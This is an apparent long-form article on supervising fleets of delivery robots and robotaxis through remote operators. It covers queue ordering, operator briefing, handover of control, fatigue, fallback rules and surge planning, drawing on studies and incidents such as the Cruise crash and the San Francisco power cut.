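In the paper's example, the agent with an urgent task has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records, and the agent with a routine task has a 10% chance. When only these two are waiting, the manager should answer the urgent one first, for an expected cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If a minor task that only the manager can resolve is also waiting, the manager should answer the routine one first, for an expected cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65. The agent with the urgent task will probably find its own answer meanwhile, which leaves the manager free for the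 minor task.

Wang and colleagues calculate how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, then add up these delays. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method's results were on average only 0.07% worse than the optimum. A robot fleet could use the same idea, but Wang and colleagues have not tested it on robots, whose requests take different lengths of time.

### Letting operators choose

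Scheduling theory also assumes that people work equally well whether they or software choose the next robot. *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, reports two experiments that tested this assumption. In both, people used several robots to search a simulated office building for victims, and rescued any robots that broke down.

In the first experiment, 30 participants each supervised six robots. In different sessions, they had no alarms, a list of all current alarms, or one alarm at a time in order of arrival. All the breakdowns were equally hard to fix, so the order of repair should not have mattered. Participants found about the same number of victims in each condition, but they reached victims sooner with the full list than with single alarms. They also noticed breakdowns sooner with the full list than without alarms, but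 not significantly sooner with single alarms than without alarms.

In the second experiment, another 30 people each supervised eight robots, which could break down in four ways that took different times to fix. The software showed either all alarms at once, one at a time in order of arrival, or one at a time with the shortest repair first. The table gives averages for a 15-minute session.

| Measure | Full list | Order of arrival | Shortest first |
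|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns fixed | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17.0 |
| Victims on camera but missed | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| Victims marked wrongly | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

People fixed no more breakdowns with shortest job first than when they chose robots freely, although shortest job first should have let them fix the most. But when they chose from the full list, they missed more victims and felt more frustrated, perhaps because choosing a robot took attention away from the search.

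The researchers became more cautious over time. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012), which first reported the second experiment, concluded that software can schedule operators' attention effectively. Considering both experiments together, Lewis and colleagues later suggested that people switch tasks less efficiently when they cannot choose the next one. Another possible explanation was that the software sent people to robots farther apart, so they had to learn new surroundings. But *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues) reanalysed the data and found no significant difference in distance between choosing freely and following a queue.

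Delivery operators don't have to look for victims, so they have more attention to spare for choosing which robot to help. But if reading the list takes 5 seconds per request, 80 requests an hour take up nearly 7 minutes of operator time. The delivery fleet's requests also take from 30 seconds to 8 minutes each, so a good automatic order has more chance to help.

### When the scores are wrong

Small mistakes in an automatic order often add little to the total loss. If the company's map omits the wheelchair ramp, the software might give C the same loss rate as A and B. C then drops to second place, and the total loss rises only from 39 to 41. If the software also overestimates the time C needs as 6 minutes instead of 4, C goes last and the total rises to 67, which is worse than the average of 55 from picking robots at random.

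Wang and colleagues also tested their method with wrong estimates, such as setting the chance that the records contain the answer to half its true value. On average, the method's results went from 0.10% worse than the optimum to at most 0.74% worse, but the worst single case was 10% worse. When the estimate of how often the person was available was too low, a simpler method that didn't account for competition between tasks did better.

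Chien, Lin and colleagues found in *Attention Allocation for Human Multi-Robot Control* (2018) that operators' underlying patterns of attention also varied with the type of queue and the reliability of the automation.

The delivery company could use Smith's rule to assign requests automatically, with separate checks for deadlines and long waits, and let operators swap the assigned robot for another. Assigning a robot is probably better than recommending one, because people in a pilot test by Swamy and colleagues found highlighted suggestions confusing and preferred the software to switch them automatically. If operators repeatedly swap away from the same kind of request, the company should check whether the loss rate or expected time for that kind of request is wrong.

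## Briefing the operator and handing control back

An operator who opens a request usually knows nothing about that robot and may have been steering a different one a minute earlier. Before they can help, they have to regain situation awareness, which the control-room software can make quick or slow. If they take control, it must be clear who is driving at each moment and when the robot's own software starts driving again.

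### What the first screen should show

Suppose a delivery robot has stopped in front of scaffolding. The live picture shows poles and netting, but not what is behind them or whether the robot has already tried to get through. The first screen should add five things.

| Information | Example for this robot | Mistake it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Why the robot asked | No gap wider than 60 cm ahead | Solving the wrong problem |
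| What it did just before | A ten-second replay of two attempts on the left | Sending it into the same gap again |
| What it proposes | A line on the live picture, passing on the right | Approving a path without seeing what it crosses |
| How long it can wait | Six minutes before it delays the next delivery | Rushing, or leaving it too long |
| What it cannot see | Shading over the area behind it and a warning that one camera is dirty | Reversing into a bollard |

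The screen should also show what each answer will make the robot do. In the school bus incident that the NTSB is investigating, the operator might have looked again if the screen had shown, under the "No" button, that the Waymo car would then pass the bus.

Some companies already provide part of this information. Zoox's operators can see and hear what the robotaxi's sensors pick up and see its planned actions, Nalevanko writes. Motional's cars send a description of the situation with their proposed plan. Neither company's letter mentions how long the car can wait or what its sensors miss.

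More information can also slow an operator down. Rea and Seo, in *Still Not Solved*, a review of interfaces for remotely controlled robots, point out that extra sensors do not always improve awareness, because people can pay attention to only so much at once. They give the example of a tablet interface that puts each kind of sensor data on a separate tab. This keeps the screen simple, but the operator takes longer to see everything. A delivery company could put the five items on the first screen and everything else one click away.

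### The cost of switching robots

When operators turn to another task, they have to keep the first robot in mind or regain awareness of it when they return. Rea and Seo write that this can delay the robot's task and add to the operator's workload.

Cummings and Mitchell measured 82 seconds for drone problems, and Nickerson and Skiena cite 161 seconds for remote driving. These figures are only upper limits on the time this takes, because they include the work that follows.

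A company can separately measure how long its operators take to regain awareness by replaying old requests to them. It can blank the screen after 5, 10 or 15 seconds and ask where the robot is, what is in its way and what would happen if it drove on. The time after which most operators answer correctly is the one to use in planning.

In the delivery fleet, an operator takes 15 seconds to get oriented, which is half the time needed for the simplest request. At 80 requests an hour, this adds up to 20 minutes of work. If a better first screen cut it to 8 seconds, the average handling time would fall from 60 to 53 seconds. With two operators, the average wait would also fall, from 48 to about 28 seconds, because they would clear the queue faster. Robots would be moving again about 27 seconds sooner, with 20 seconds saved in waiting and 7 in handling.

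An operator who stops driving one robot to answer a 30-second question about another then needs about 15 seconds to get oriented again, so the first robot stands still for 45 seconds. Operators should therefore finish what they are doing unless the new request is much more urgent.

For the same reason, when a robot gets stuck a second time at the same scaffolding, its request should go to the operator who just helped it. But the request should wait for that operator only if they will be free within 15 seconds, because that is how much time their knowledge saves.

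### Robots that put questions to the operator

*Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003) describes a system in which one person drove two wheeled robots from a handheld computer and the robots could ask for help. In an indoor surveillance test, a robot that detected movement sent a picture with the moving area outlined, asked whether this was an intruder, and said it would follow the person if the answer was yes. The operator therefore had the reason for the question, the evidence and the consequence in one place. In an outdoor test, both robots could have questions at once, and software showed the most urgent one first.

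Eight volunteers then used the system to explore a cluttered laboratory with a single robot. The researchers observed and interviewed them but did not measure performance. When the robot had a question, an indicator flashed on the screen. The volunteers had to press it, read the question and send an answer, and could not drive while doing so. Some put off answering for long periods, especially when the driving required precision. Questions should therefore appear beside the driving controls without covering them.

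Two of the eight noticed that the robot asked "Can I drive through?" in tight spots, and they used the question in an unexpected way. They drove the robot up to a doorway, waited for the question and answered yes. The other six could not get the robot through narrow gaps. If a question gives the operator an extra ability, as this one did, the designer should provide that ability through a button that everyone can find.

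People also inferred too much from the robot's questions. One participant tried to answer quickly, assuming that a question from the robot was probably urgent, but the robot sometimes asked when the answer made little difference. Another thought the robot would repeat a question until the user gave in. Showing how long the robot can wait would correct the first impression, and showing what has changed since the last answer would help with the second.

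The volunteers could also ask the robot questions, but rarely did. One said they expected the robot to raise anything important. Designers should therefore make the robot give warnings without waiting to be asked.

### A 3D map in place of video

Video can mislead an operator about where the robot is. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) describes a robot approaching a doorway. The door frame leaves the camera's view before the robot reaches it, so the operator sees the next room and thinks the robot is already through. If the robot then stops to avoid hitting the frame, the operator cannot see why.

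The researchers built a 3D map that people could view from the robot's position, from above or from anywhere in between. They tested it with 64 visitors to a science centre in St. Louis, most of them high-school students. Each had three minutes to explore a maze with a robot on another floor. Everyone had a flat map. Half also had live video, and the other half had the 3D map instead. The robot stopped itself before a collision, and the joystick vibrated if the person kept pushing towards the obstacle.

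| Average per person | Video | 3D map |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick messages | 1,229 | 1,057 |
| Vibrations caused by steering errors | 14.3 | 11.0 |
| Feeling of control, out of 10 | 7.1 | 7.2 |

People using the 3D map sent 14% fewer joystick messages and made 23% fewer errors, but the two groups explored about the same area. Bruemmer and colleagues treat joystick messages as an indirect measure of workload. This measure counts hand movements, so someone could send fewer messages while thinking just as hard.

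The interface with the 3D map needed 64,000 bits a second, whereas the video alone needed 3 million. A control room could therefore switch to a map when a robot's connection is too weak for clear video.

The map cannot replace video in every task. Software made it by extending a flat laser map upwards, so it could show a wall but not wet cement, a written sign or a child's expression, none of which were needed to explore a maze. The researchers expected the best interface to combine the map with video, and their map could already display still pictures from the camera at the right places. A delivery robot's operator could use video to recognise scaffolding and the map to judge the gap.

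### What draws an operator's eye

Even a good display doesn't help if the operator is looking elsewhere. *Attune* reports an experiment in which 12 people new to the system each watched eight minutes of recorded video from two robots doing household tasks or searching a hallway. The screen showed six camera views, and an eye tracker recorded when people looked from one robot to the other.

The researchers divided each action's share of these glances by its share of the time. An action that took 10% of the time but drew 20% of the glances would score 2. Precise gripper movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1.

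A stopped robot may attract the least attention just when it needs help. One participant was bored when a robot got stuck and looked again only when the robot seemed to have found a new object. An alert has to make the stopped robot stand out more than the busy ones beside it. While an operator is driving one robot, the software could hide video from the others and show only their urgent requests.

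People who watched the same kind of scene largely agreed about which actions drew their gaze. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), their agreement was between 0.54 and 0.70, compared with 0.24 across all scenes. However, each person saw a different recording and had to talk to the robots while watching, which may have changed where they looked. The study did not test alerts or live fleets.

*Attune* proposes recording each operator's habits before work starts so that designers can adjust the robots' behaviour to suit that operator. It also recommends limiting how long a company keeps the recordings and what it uses them for, because an employer could use them to monitor staff.

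### Taking control and giving it back

Some requests need only an answer. If the operator has to drive, the delivery company could use this procedure:

1. The robot stops where it can wait safely. If it is somewhere dangerous, its software first completes the fallback.
2. The operator reads the first screen and presses a button to accept control. Opening the request does not transfer control. The robot accepts only if its connection and its own systems pass a check.
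3. The robot obeys that operator alone. Its software stops choosing where to go but can still brake, and other operators can watch without steering.
4. A coloured border on the operator's screen and a light on the robot show that a person is driving.
5. Control expires if the connection drops or the operator sends no command for ten seconds. The robot then stops and waits.
6. Before handback, the operator stops the robot. Its software shows its estimated position and the route it plans to take, and the operator checks both.
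7. The operator returns control and watches until the robot has travelled 10 m by itself. If it stops sooner, the request goes back to the same person.

The robot should wait after the operator's control expires, because returning to autonomous control automatically could set it moving when nobody expects it to. For example, the operator might have looked away just after turning the robot towards the road.

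The check before handback matters because the original problem may still be there. If the operator leaves the robot facing the scaffolding, its software may plan the same route and get stuck again. The robot's position estimate may also have drifted while the operator was driving.

Watching the robot travel 10 m at 3 mph takes about 7.5 seconds. That adds little to an eight-minute drive, but doing it after all 80 requests would take 10 minutes of operator time an hour. After a simple answer, software can check that the robot has resumed and call an operator only if it has not.

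Tesla's cars already follow part of this procedure by checking the connection and their own systems before accepting commands. In remote assistance, the robot's software always keeps control, but some steps still apply. Only one operator should answer each request, and an answer should expire if it arrives too late. DuPuis writes that May Mobility's system prevents its vehicles from carrying out expired commands.

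### When software and operator compete for control

In the real-robot experiment where Chiou and colleagues found a conflict over control, 12 people searched offices for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood for victims. After leaving each office, they had to mark their finds on a floor plan. Everyone did the search three times, once under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Time to finish | Changes of control | Workload score |
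|---|---|---|---|
| Operator drives throughout | 366 s | – | 38.9 |
| Only the operator can switch | 328 s | 9.1 | 25.9 |
| Operator or software can switch | 350 s | 15.1 | 29.9 |

People finished significantly faster when they could switch control than when they had to drive the whole time. Letting the software switch control as well did not make them any faster, and the difference between the two switching arrangements was not statistically significant. The software started 3.4 of the 15.1 changes of control. Operators made the rest, partly to undo what the software had done.

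The conflict arose because the software compared the robot's movement with an efficient route to its destination. Some operators drove the robot closer to a hazard sign to read it, or manoeuvred slowly through a narrow entrance. The software treated this as poor driving and switched to autonomous control, so the operators switched back. Many participants said they generally trusted the software but felt restricted by it.

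Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer. The conflict may have wasted time, or the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already struggling. The software had to wait a couple of seconds between switches, but that was too short to prevent the problem.

Chiou and colleagues suggest that software should predict what the operator is trying to do, explain why it is requesting control and let the operator refuse. Bruemmer and colleagues had dealt with a similar conflict when an earlier version of their robot started a routine to free itself while people were still steering. This confused some people, so the researchers made the robot ask permission first.

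Software cannot get permission to take control from an operator who has fainted or lost the connection. Chiou and colleagues see this as a reason to let software take control. For a delivery robot, stopping is usually enough, and it leaves no doubt about who is driving when the operator returns.

### A third person at the Austin shooting

Sometimes the person best placed to move a robot is standing next to it. Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people in the nightlife district of Austin, Texas. A Waymo car near the scene tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, in front of an ambulance. According to Fox News' *Waymo autonomous car blocks ambulance crew responding to deadly Austin mass shooting*, the car repeatedly moved and stopped while bystanders shouted at it. The ambulance took another route.

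Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* gives a timeline based on a bystander's video. A police officer arrived after about 30 seconds and used his phone to scan a code on the car and contact Waymo. About 30 seconds later, he could get in. With Waymo's staff on the line, he then took nearly a minute to switch off the driving software and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes.

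In this handover, the car's software had control but did not clear the road, and Waymo's remote staff could advise the car but not drive it. Natario (2026) reports in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* that the officer could be heard telling the operator that the car needed to move. But the officer could not move it until he had got in and switched off the software.

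The officer therefore spent most of the time after he arrived getting control of the car, not understanding the scene. A better briefing for the remote operator might have helped before he arrived, but a faster way to release the car would have helped more afterwards. That release method would also have to keep out anyone who wanted to steal the car or drive it into a crowd. Remote staff could check through the cameras that the person was an officer, then unlock the car and switch off its driving software in one step.

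Local emergency officials said the car had not significantly hindered the response, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). That depended on the ambulance having another way through. Cooper Lohr, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, told Axios that blocking an ambulance during any emergency was unacceptable.

Remote staff had more success a few minutes later at another junction, where firefighters found four or five Waymo cars in a line with ambulances backing up behind them. The Austin Chronicle reports that police and firefighters tried hand signals while the traffic lights went through several cycles. The cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote assistance. Nobody had to get into a car this time, but the crews lost several minutes before reaching remote staff. A direct line for emergency services would be useful in both cases.

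A police officer could push a delivery robot aside if its wheels turned freely. The company could fit a switch that releases the wheels and alerts the control room that someone has taken over. The software should then stay off until an operator confirms that the robot may leave. Otherwise, a robot that someone just pushed out of an ambulance's way might drive straight back into the road.

### Skills and retraining

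The procedure works only if operators can use the controls they take over. McNamara writes that Waymo tests its operators on each type of request before they handle it live, and that its software gives them only the tools they have qualified for. Applicants also take colour vision and spatial recognition tests. May Mobility's trainees start in simulations and then help real vehicles under supervision, first on private roads and later on public ones.

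Operators also need training when their tools change or the service area expands. Zoox retrains its operators in both cases and tests them regularly. With only a fixed schedule, such as Waymo's retraining every six months, an operator could use a changed screen for months without practice.

The companies respond differently to operators' mistakes. Waymo immediately withdraws an operator's certification and requires further training. Tesla takes operators off duty for coaching if an audit finds a gap in their knowledge. Interiano writes that Aurora investigates how an error happened and may change its tools or procedures. Retraining one person makes sense if others would have answered correctly, but if several operators make the same mistake, the screen or the question probably needs changing.

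If supervisors put too much weight on speed when they judge performance, operators may answer before they understand the scene. Waymo measures correctness as well as handling time, and Motional measures successful assistance as well as the time needed to connect and resolve a request. A delivery company could compare handling times only among correct answers to the same kind of request.

### Shifts, breaks and fatigue

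Four of the companies that wrote to Senator Markey described their operators' hours in some detail.

| Company | Length of shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks, away from the desk |
| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, including nights | Operators can log out when tired |
| Tesla | About 8.5 hours | Two of 15 minutes and a 30-minute lunch |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, by day | 10 minutes per 75 worked and a 30-minute lunch |

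Stretches of work between breaks average about an hour at May Mobility and nearly two hours at Tesla. Even an hour is probably too long for passive watching, since Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton found that hazard detection declined markedly within 40 minutes. But operators who answer one request after another are not watching passively, so their performance may hold up better. The vigilance findings apply more to a quiet control room, where an operator may wait a long time for the next request.

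Short breaks may not relieve fatigue from a long day or a lost night's sleep. A 40-minute experiment cannot show how well someone works in the twelfth hour of a shift, so it neither supports nor rules out Aurora's schedule. Aurora trains its operators to manage fatigue and lets them take time off for it.

Operators also need to feel free to say they are tired. May Mobility removes tired operators from duty without disciplining them, and Aurora forbids retaliation against those who report fatigue. Tesla's operators do not have to continue if they report symptoms, Steakley writes, but they can lose their jobs for working while drowsy. That encourages them to report tiredness early, but those who have already worked part of a shift while drowsy have a reason to hide it.

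A company can check whether its own operators make more mistakes late in a shift by reviewing their answers from the second hour and the last. In the delivery fleet, at about 40 requests an hour, 50 operator shifts would provide 2,000 answers from each of those hours. If the error rate had risen from 1% to 2%, supervisors would find about 20 mistakes in the second hour's answers and 40 in the last hour's, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. They should compare requests of similar difficulty, because the last hour may also be the darkest.

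If three operators in the delivery fleet followed May Mobility's pattern and took breaks in turn, two would be working for 30 minutes of each 85-minute cycle and all three for the other 55. An operator driving a robot when a break was due would finish the drive first, because a colleague would have to stop the robot and get oriented before taking over.

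## Planning for late answers and many requests at once

Even trained, rested and well-briefed operators can answer too late if the queue is long or the connection has failed. The robot then has to rely on its fallback, such as stopping and waiting. This is usually a nuisance at most when one robot does it, but forty robots stopping at the same time for the same reason can block a neighbourhood, so a company has to plan for that case separately.

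### Where a robot can wait

A delivery robot can wait safely on a wide pavement but not in the road, so what it does when no operator answers has to depend on where it is. The robot has to recognise its location without the control room's help, since a failed link may be why nobody is answering.

The delivery company could use the rules below. The four minutes comes from a normal day, when its two operators resolve about 95% of requests within that time.

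| Where the robot is | While it waits | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wide pavement | Stands close to the wall | After 15 minutes, turns back or waits for collection |
| Wheelchair ramp or narrow pavement | Backs up to the last wide place | As on a wide pavement |
| Kerb before a crossing | Stands clear of the ramp | After four minutes, takes another route |
| In the road | Does not wait, and drives to the nearest kerb it can reach safely | Staff go to it at once if it can't reach a kerb |

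Even backing off a ramp carries some risk, because the robot is moving while its software is unsure of its surroundings. The robot needs rear sensors, and it should stay where it is if they are dirty.

For road vehicles, a fallback ends in a minimal risk condition. Bryant Walker Smith calls for a minimum standard for what counts as one in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. He says a car that pauses in an active traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of SAE's scale, not level 4. At level 3 a person has to take over when the software cannot handle a situation, while a level 4 vehicle has to make itself safe.

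### What companies say their vehicles do

Senator Markey asked the seven companies how they plan for a failed or poor connection. A dash means the company did not answer this question in its letter.

| Company | If the link fails | If the link works but nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway | The same |
| Motional | Moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops | Stays stopped, and staff may go to it |
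| Nuro | Comes to a "safe state" | – |
| Waymo | Drives on to find a suitable place to pull over | – |
| Zoox | Can drive on, or pull over by itself | – |
| May Mobility | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

DuPuis says May Mobility's policies on this are confidential, and in its letter Tesla gives a similar reason for leaving some questions out. Phrases such as "safe state" also don't specify whether the vehicle may stop in a traffic lane.

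Most of the letters describe a lost link, which software can detect and react to. An unanswered request is harder to plan for because nothing has broken, and the answer may come in two seconds or twenty minutes. So a company has to set a time limit, after which the vehicle stops waiting and moves somewhere safer. Aurora's rule that a lorry must be just as safe without an answer covers both lost links and unanswered requests. Waymo's cars had no time limit that worked at dark traffic lights during the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, when hundreds of them were in the city.

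### The Cruise crash

Pulling over is not always safer than staying still. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise (2024) filed an investigation report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services. In an analysis included in the report, the engineering consultancy Exponent gives these times, measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

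| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| 0.78 s before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, after braking for a quarter of a second |
| 1.78 s after | The car stops |
| 3.8 s after | The car is moving again, and its traction control reacts to her body resisting the movement |
| 5.8 s after | The software finds that one wheel has turned by a different amount from the others, and starts an immediate stop |
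| 8.8 s after | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

The car drove on because of two errors. First, its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Second, its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software looked for a better place to stop even though the car was already in the outermost lane. If either the collision type or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

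Remote staff had almost no chance to prevent this, because only about nine seconds passed between the impact and the final stop. A delivery operator in the worked example needs 15 seconds just to get oriented. Notes from Cruise's own interviews say that one operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, and that another saw the car already pulling over. The lawyers investigating the crash could not question either operator, and Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never settled exactly what the team saw.

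A faster operator would therefore have helped only if the car had waited for one. After a possible collision with a person, a vehicle should stay still until somebody has checked around and underneath it, unless staying is clearly more dangerous, as it would be on a railway line. McNamara writes that Waymo's cars instead alert an operator within about 100 milliseconds of a collision, but pull over with or without the operator's confirmation. Pulling over without confirmation makes sense after a scrape on a motorway, as long as the software can tell a scrape from a person under the car.

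A delivery robot is light enough for a stricter rule. If its bumper switch closes and its motors then meet unusual resistance, it should stop, stay stopped and call an operator, even in the road.

### When robots share a cause of trouble

The queue calculations for the delivery fleet assumed that its robots get into trouble independently, which isn't true in a storm. Suppose heavy rain makes every robot ask for help after 5 minutes of running instead of 30, and each request still takes a minute to handle. If robots never had to wait for an operator, each would ask every 6 minutes and the fleet would send 400 requests an hour, but the two operators can answer only 120.

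The robots then spend most of their time in the queue. If 40 robots share 120 answers an hour, each gets one every 20 minutes. In that time, it runs for 5 minutes, gets help for 1 and waits for 14. At any moment, about 10 robots are moving, 2 are getting help and 28 are waiting.

If one hour in 50 is like this, average demand rises only from 77 requests an hour to about 84. A company that staffs for the average would see no reason to hire more people, even though three-quarters of its robots would stop in the storm.

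A larger fleet has the same problem. With 400 robots and 20 operators, random variation almost disappears, and on a normal day requests hardly wait. But if all 400 robots are in the same storm, each still gets only one answer every 20 minutes, because there are 20 robots per operator. Sharing operators helps in a surge only if some of the robots they supervise are elsewhere, such as in a city with better weather.

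The queue also fills quickly. If all the robots are running when the storm begins, about 9 are waiting after two minutes and 18 after five. When the rain stops, two operators still need 14 minutes to help the 28 waiting robots, and the robots they free soon send new requests.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Smart Cities Dive, the utility PG&E said the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, affecting about 130,000 customers.

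Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks an operator to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the company reported three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In a later filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) said the cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours.

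At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number. Waymo has not said why they rose then. The sun had just set, so darkness may have made the cars less certain, and gridlock may have made junctions harder to read. Answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions, blocking the traffic behind.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. It told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Some had been returning since about 3 pm because the depots themselves had lost power. The service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

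The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describe the same hours from the city's side. At 5:14 pm, dispatchers sent an ambulance, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when somebody would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:43, dispatchers reported a car completely blocking a street that a fire crew needed, and a dispatcher was still on hold ten minutes later. Firefighters also had to move a Waymo car at the burning substation so that other crews could get in.

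City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one employee was on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor then contacted the company himself, as he had on 8 June 2025 after dispatchers made five calls without an effective response. Waymo therefore already had a warning that its hotline could fail in an emergency.

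### How many cars stopped, and for how long

Waymo at first refused to tell the CPUC how many cars had stalled. At a conference on 9 January, its representative spoke only of a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company published figures showing that 829 of its cars had spent time in the area of the power cut between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which the car met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help.

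More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 according to the county's transport authority, SFCTA, someone had to go and move the car. The 1,593 stops involved at most 829 cars, although SFCTA's summary says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

Waymo points out that not all the stops were at dark traffic lights, since some cars were stuck in traffic. It also says that nobody can be sure whether a car needed help without reviewing each stop. These are fair objections to treating all 1,593 stops as failures. However, the city's own records miss many cases because its staff were busy with the emergency. SFMTA found reports of 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

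Response times are the biggest gap in the record. Waymo says in its filing only that they were "longer than typical". At a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026, the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many vehicles it has per operator, according to SFCTA. The 1,593 stops, at two minutes or more each, add up to at least 53 hours, but the true total could be many times higher.

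Most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. When new trips stop, the cars already on the streets still have to get through the same junctions to reach a depot.

### Waymo's explanation and its critics

Waymo says the confirmation requests were a sensible precaution that did not suit a larger fleet. It introduced them early in its deployment and says they worked in smaller power cuts. At the hearing, its managers were asked why the company had not withdrawn the cars sooner. According to The Voice of San Francisco, they said that they wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Neither reason prevented Waymo from refusing new bookings in the afternoon while letting existing trips finish.

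Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car did roughly what its designers intended by stopping to ask for help when unsure, but the company's plan for hundreds of cars doing this together failed. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, co-author of the drone experiment with four planning displays, also saw in the incident a limit of remote help and a need to regulate how companies use it.

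Before Waymo published its own explanation, Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the link might have failed, the cars might have rejected the operators' answers, or the company might have managed its queue badly. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut did knock out mobile networks. But Waymo says requests arrived faster than its operators could answer them, so many cars must still have had a connection.

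Poor queue management can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Smith has seen companies struggle to sort, assign and reassign requests when there are too many. He has also seen robotaxis block one another. An operator who helps a car at the back of such a jam can't get it moving until someone frees the car at the front, so a dispatch program that treats each car separately can waste operators' time.

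Waymo has not published the number of requests, which would help show whether it had too few operators. If half of the 7,000 crossings fell in the worst hour and each needed a minute of an operator's time, that hour would have brought about 58 hours of work. Waymo had about 70 operators on duty worldwide two months later, and they also covered other cities, so it would have had too few people. If only a quarter of those crossings needed a confirmation and each took 30 seconds, the total would have been about 7 hours of work. Seventy operators should have managed that, and the fault would more likely lie in how requests reached them. Both calculations leave out cars that asked repeatedly or never got across.

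Tesla used the incident to argue for its own service. In a filing to the CPUC that Electrek published, it said its cars had completed all their rides that day without interruption. But those cars use driver assistance, with a person at the wheel. A surge of help requests cannot overload a service with one driver per car, but such a service also saves no labour.

### Five ways to handle a surge

A company can answer a shared question once for all its robots, have them ask for help less often, call in more operators, run fewer robots, or withdraw the whole fleet. The table shows the first four options applied to the delivery fleet's storm, using the queue model corrected for stopped robots. It omits withdrawal, which would leave no robots moving.

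| Change during the storm | Robots moving | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None (40 robots, two operators) | 10 | 14 minutes |
| One shared answer replaces three-quarters of requests | 35 | 1.8 minutes |
| Robots drop half of their requests | 20 | 9 minutes |
| Seven operators instead of two | 31 | 23 seconds |
| 16 robots in service instead of 40 | 10 | 2.2 minutes |

**One answer for many robots** is the best remedy when their requests are really the same. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars the reason the traffic lights are dark. At the hearing, its product manager Chinmay Jain said the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Each car still has to check that nobody is on the crossing, because the shared answer only covers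 the power cut. A wrong answer for a whole region could also mislead hundreds of cars, whereas the operator who answered "No" about the school bus misled one. A second person should therefore approve each shared answer, which should apply to a marked area and expire after a set time.

**Dropping requests** works if many of them are only precautions. McNamara writes that Waymo's cars may contact an operator even when they can confidently proceed. By the cost rule for help requests, the threshold for asking should rise as the queue grows. The danger is that robots would then stop asking for help as a precaution in the strangest conditions they have met. The delivery company should drop only the kinds of request for which operators have almost always approved the robot's plan, and check this against records from bad weather rather than ordinary days. A robot that is unsure whether a road is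 clear should still stay on the pavement.

**Reserve staff** help whatever the cause, but each extra operator in the storm keeps only about five more robots moving. For a fleet of 40, paying five more people to staff the control room all year would not be worthwhile when they are needed for only one hour in 50. The company could instead train office staff to answer the simplest requests, though most of the fleet would already have stopped before they could start. Nalevanko writes that Zoox can bring in extra operators when it needs them. A second centre can also help, particularly in another city that the same power cut or storm is unlikely to reach.

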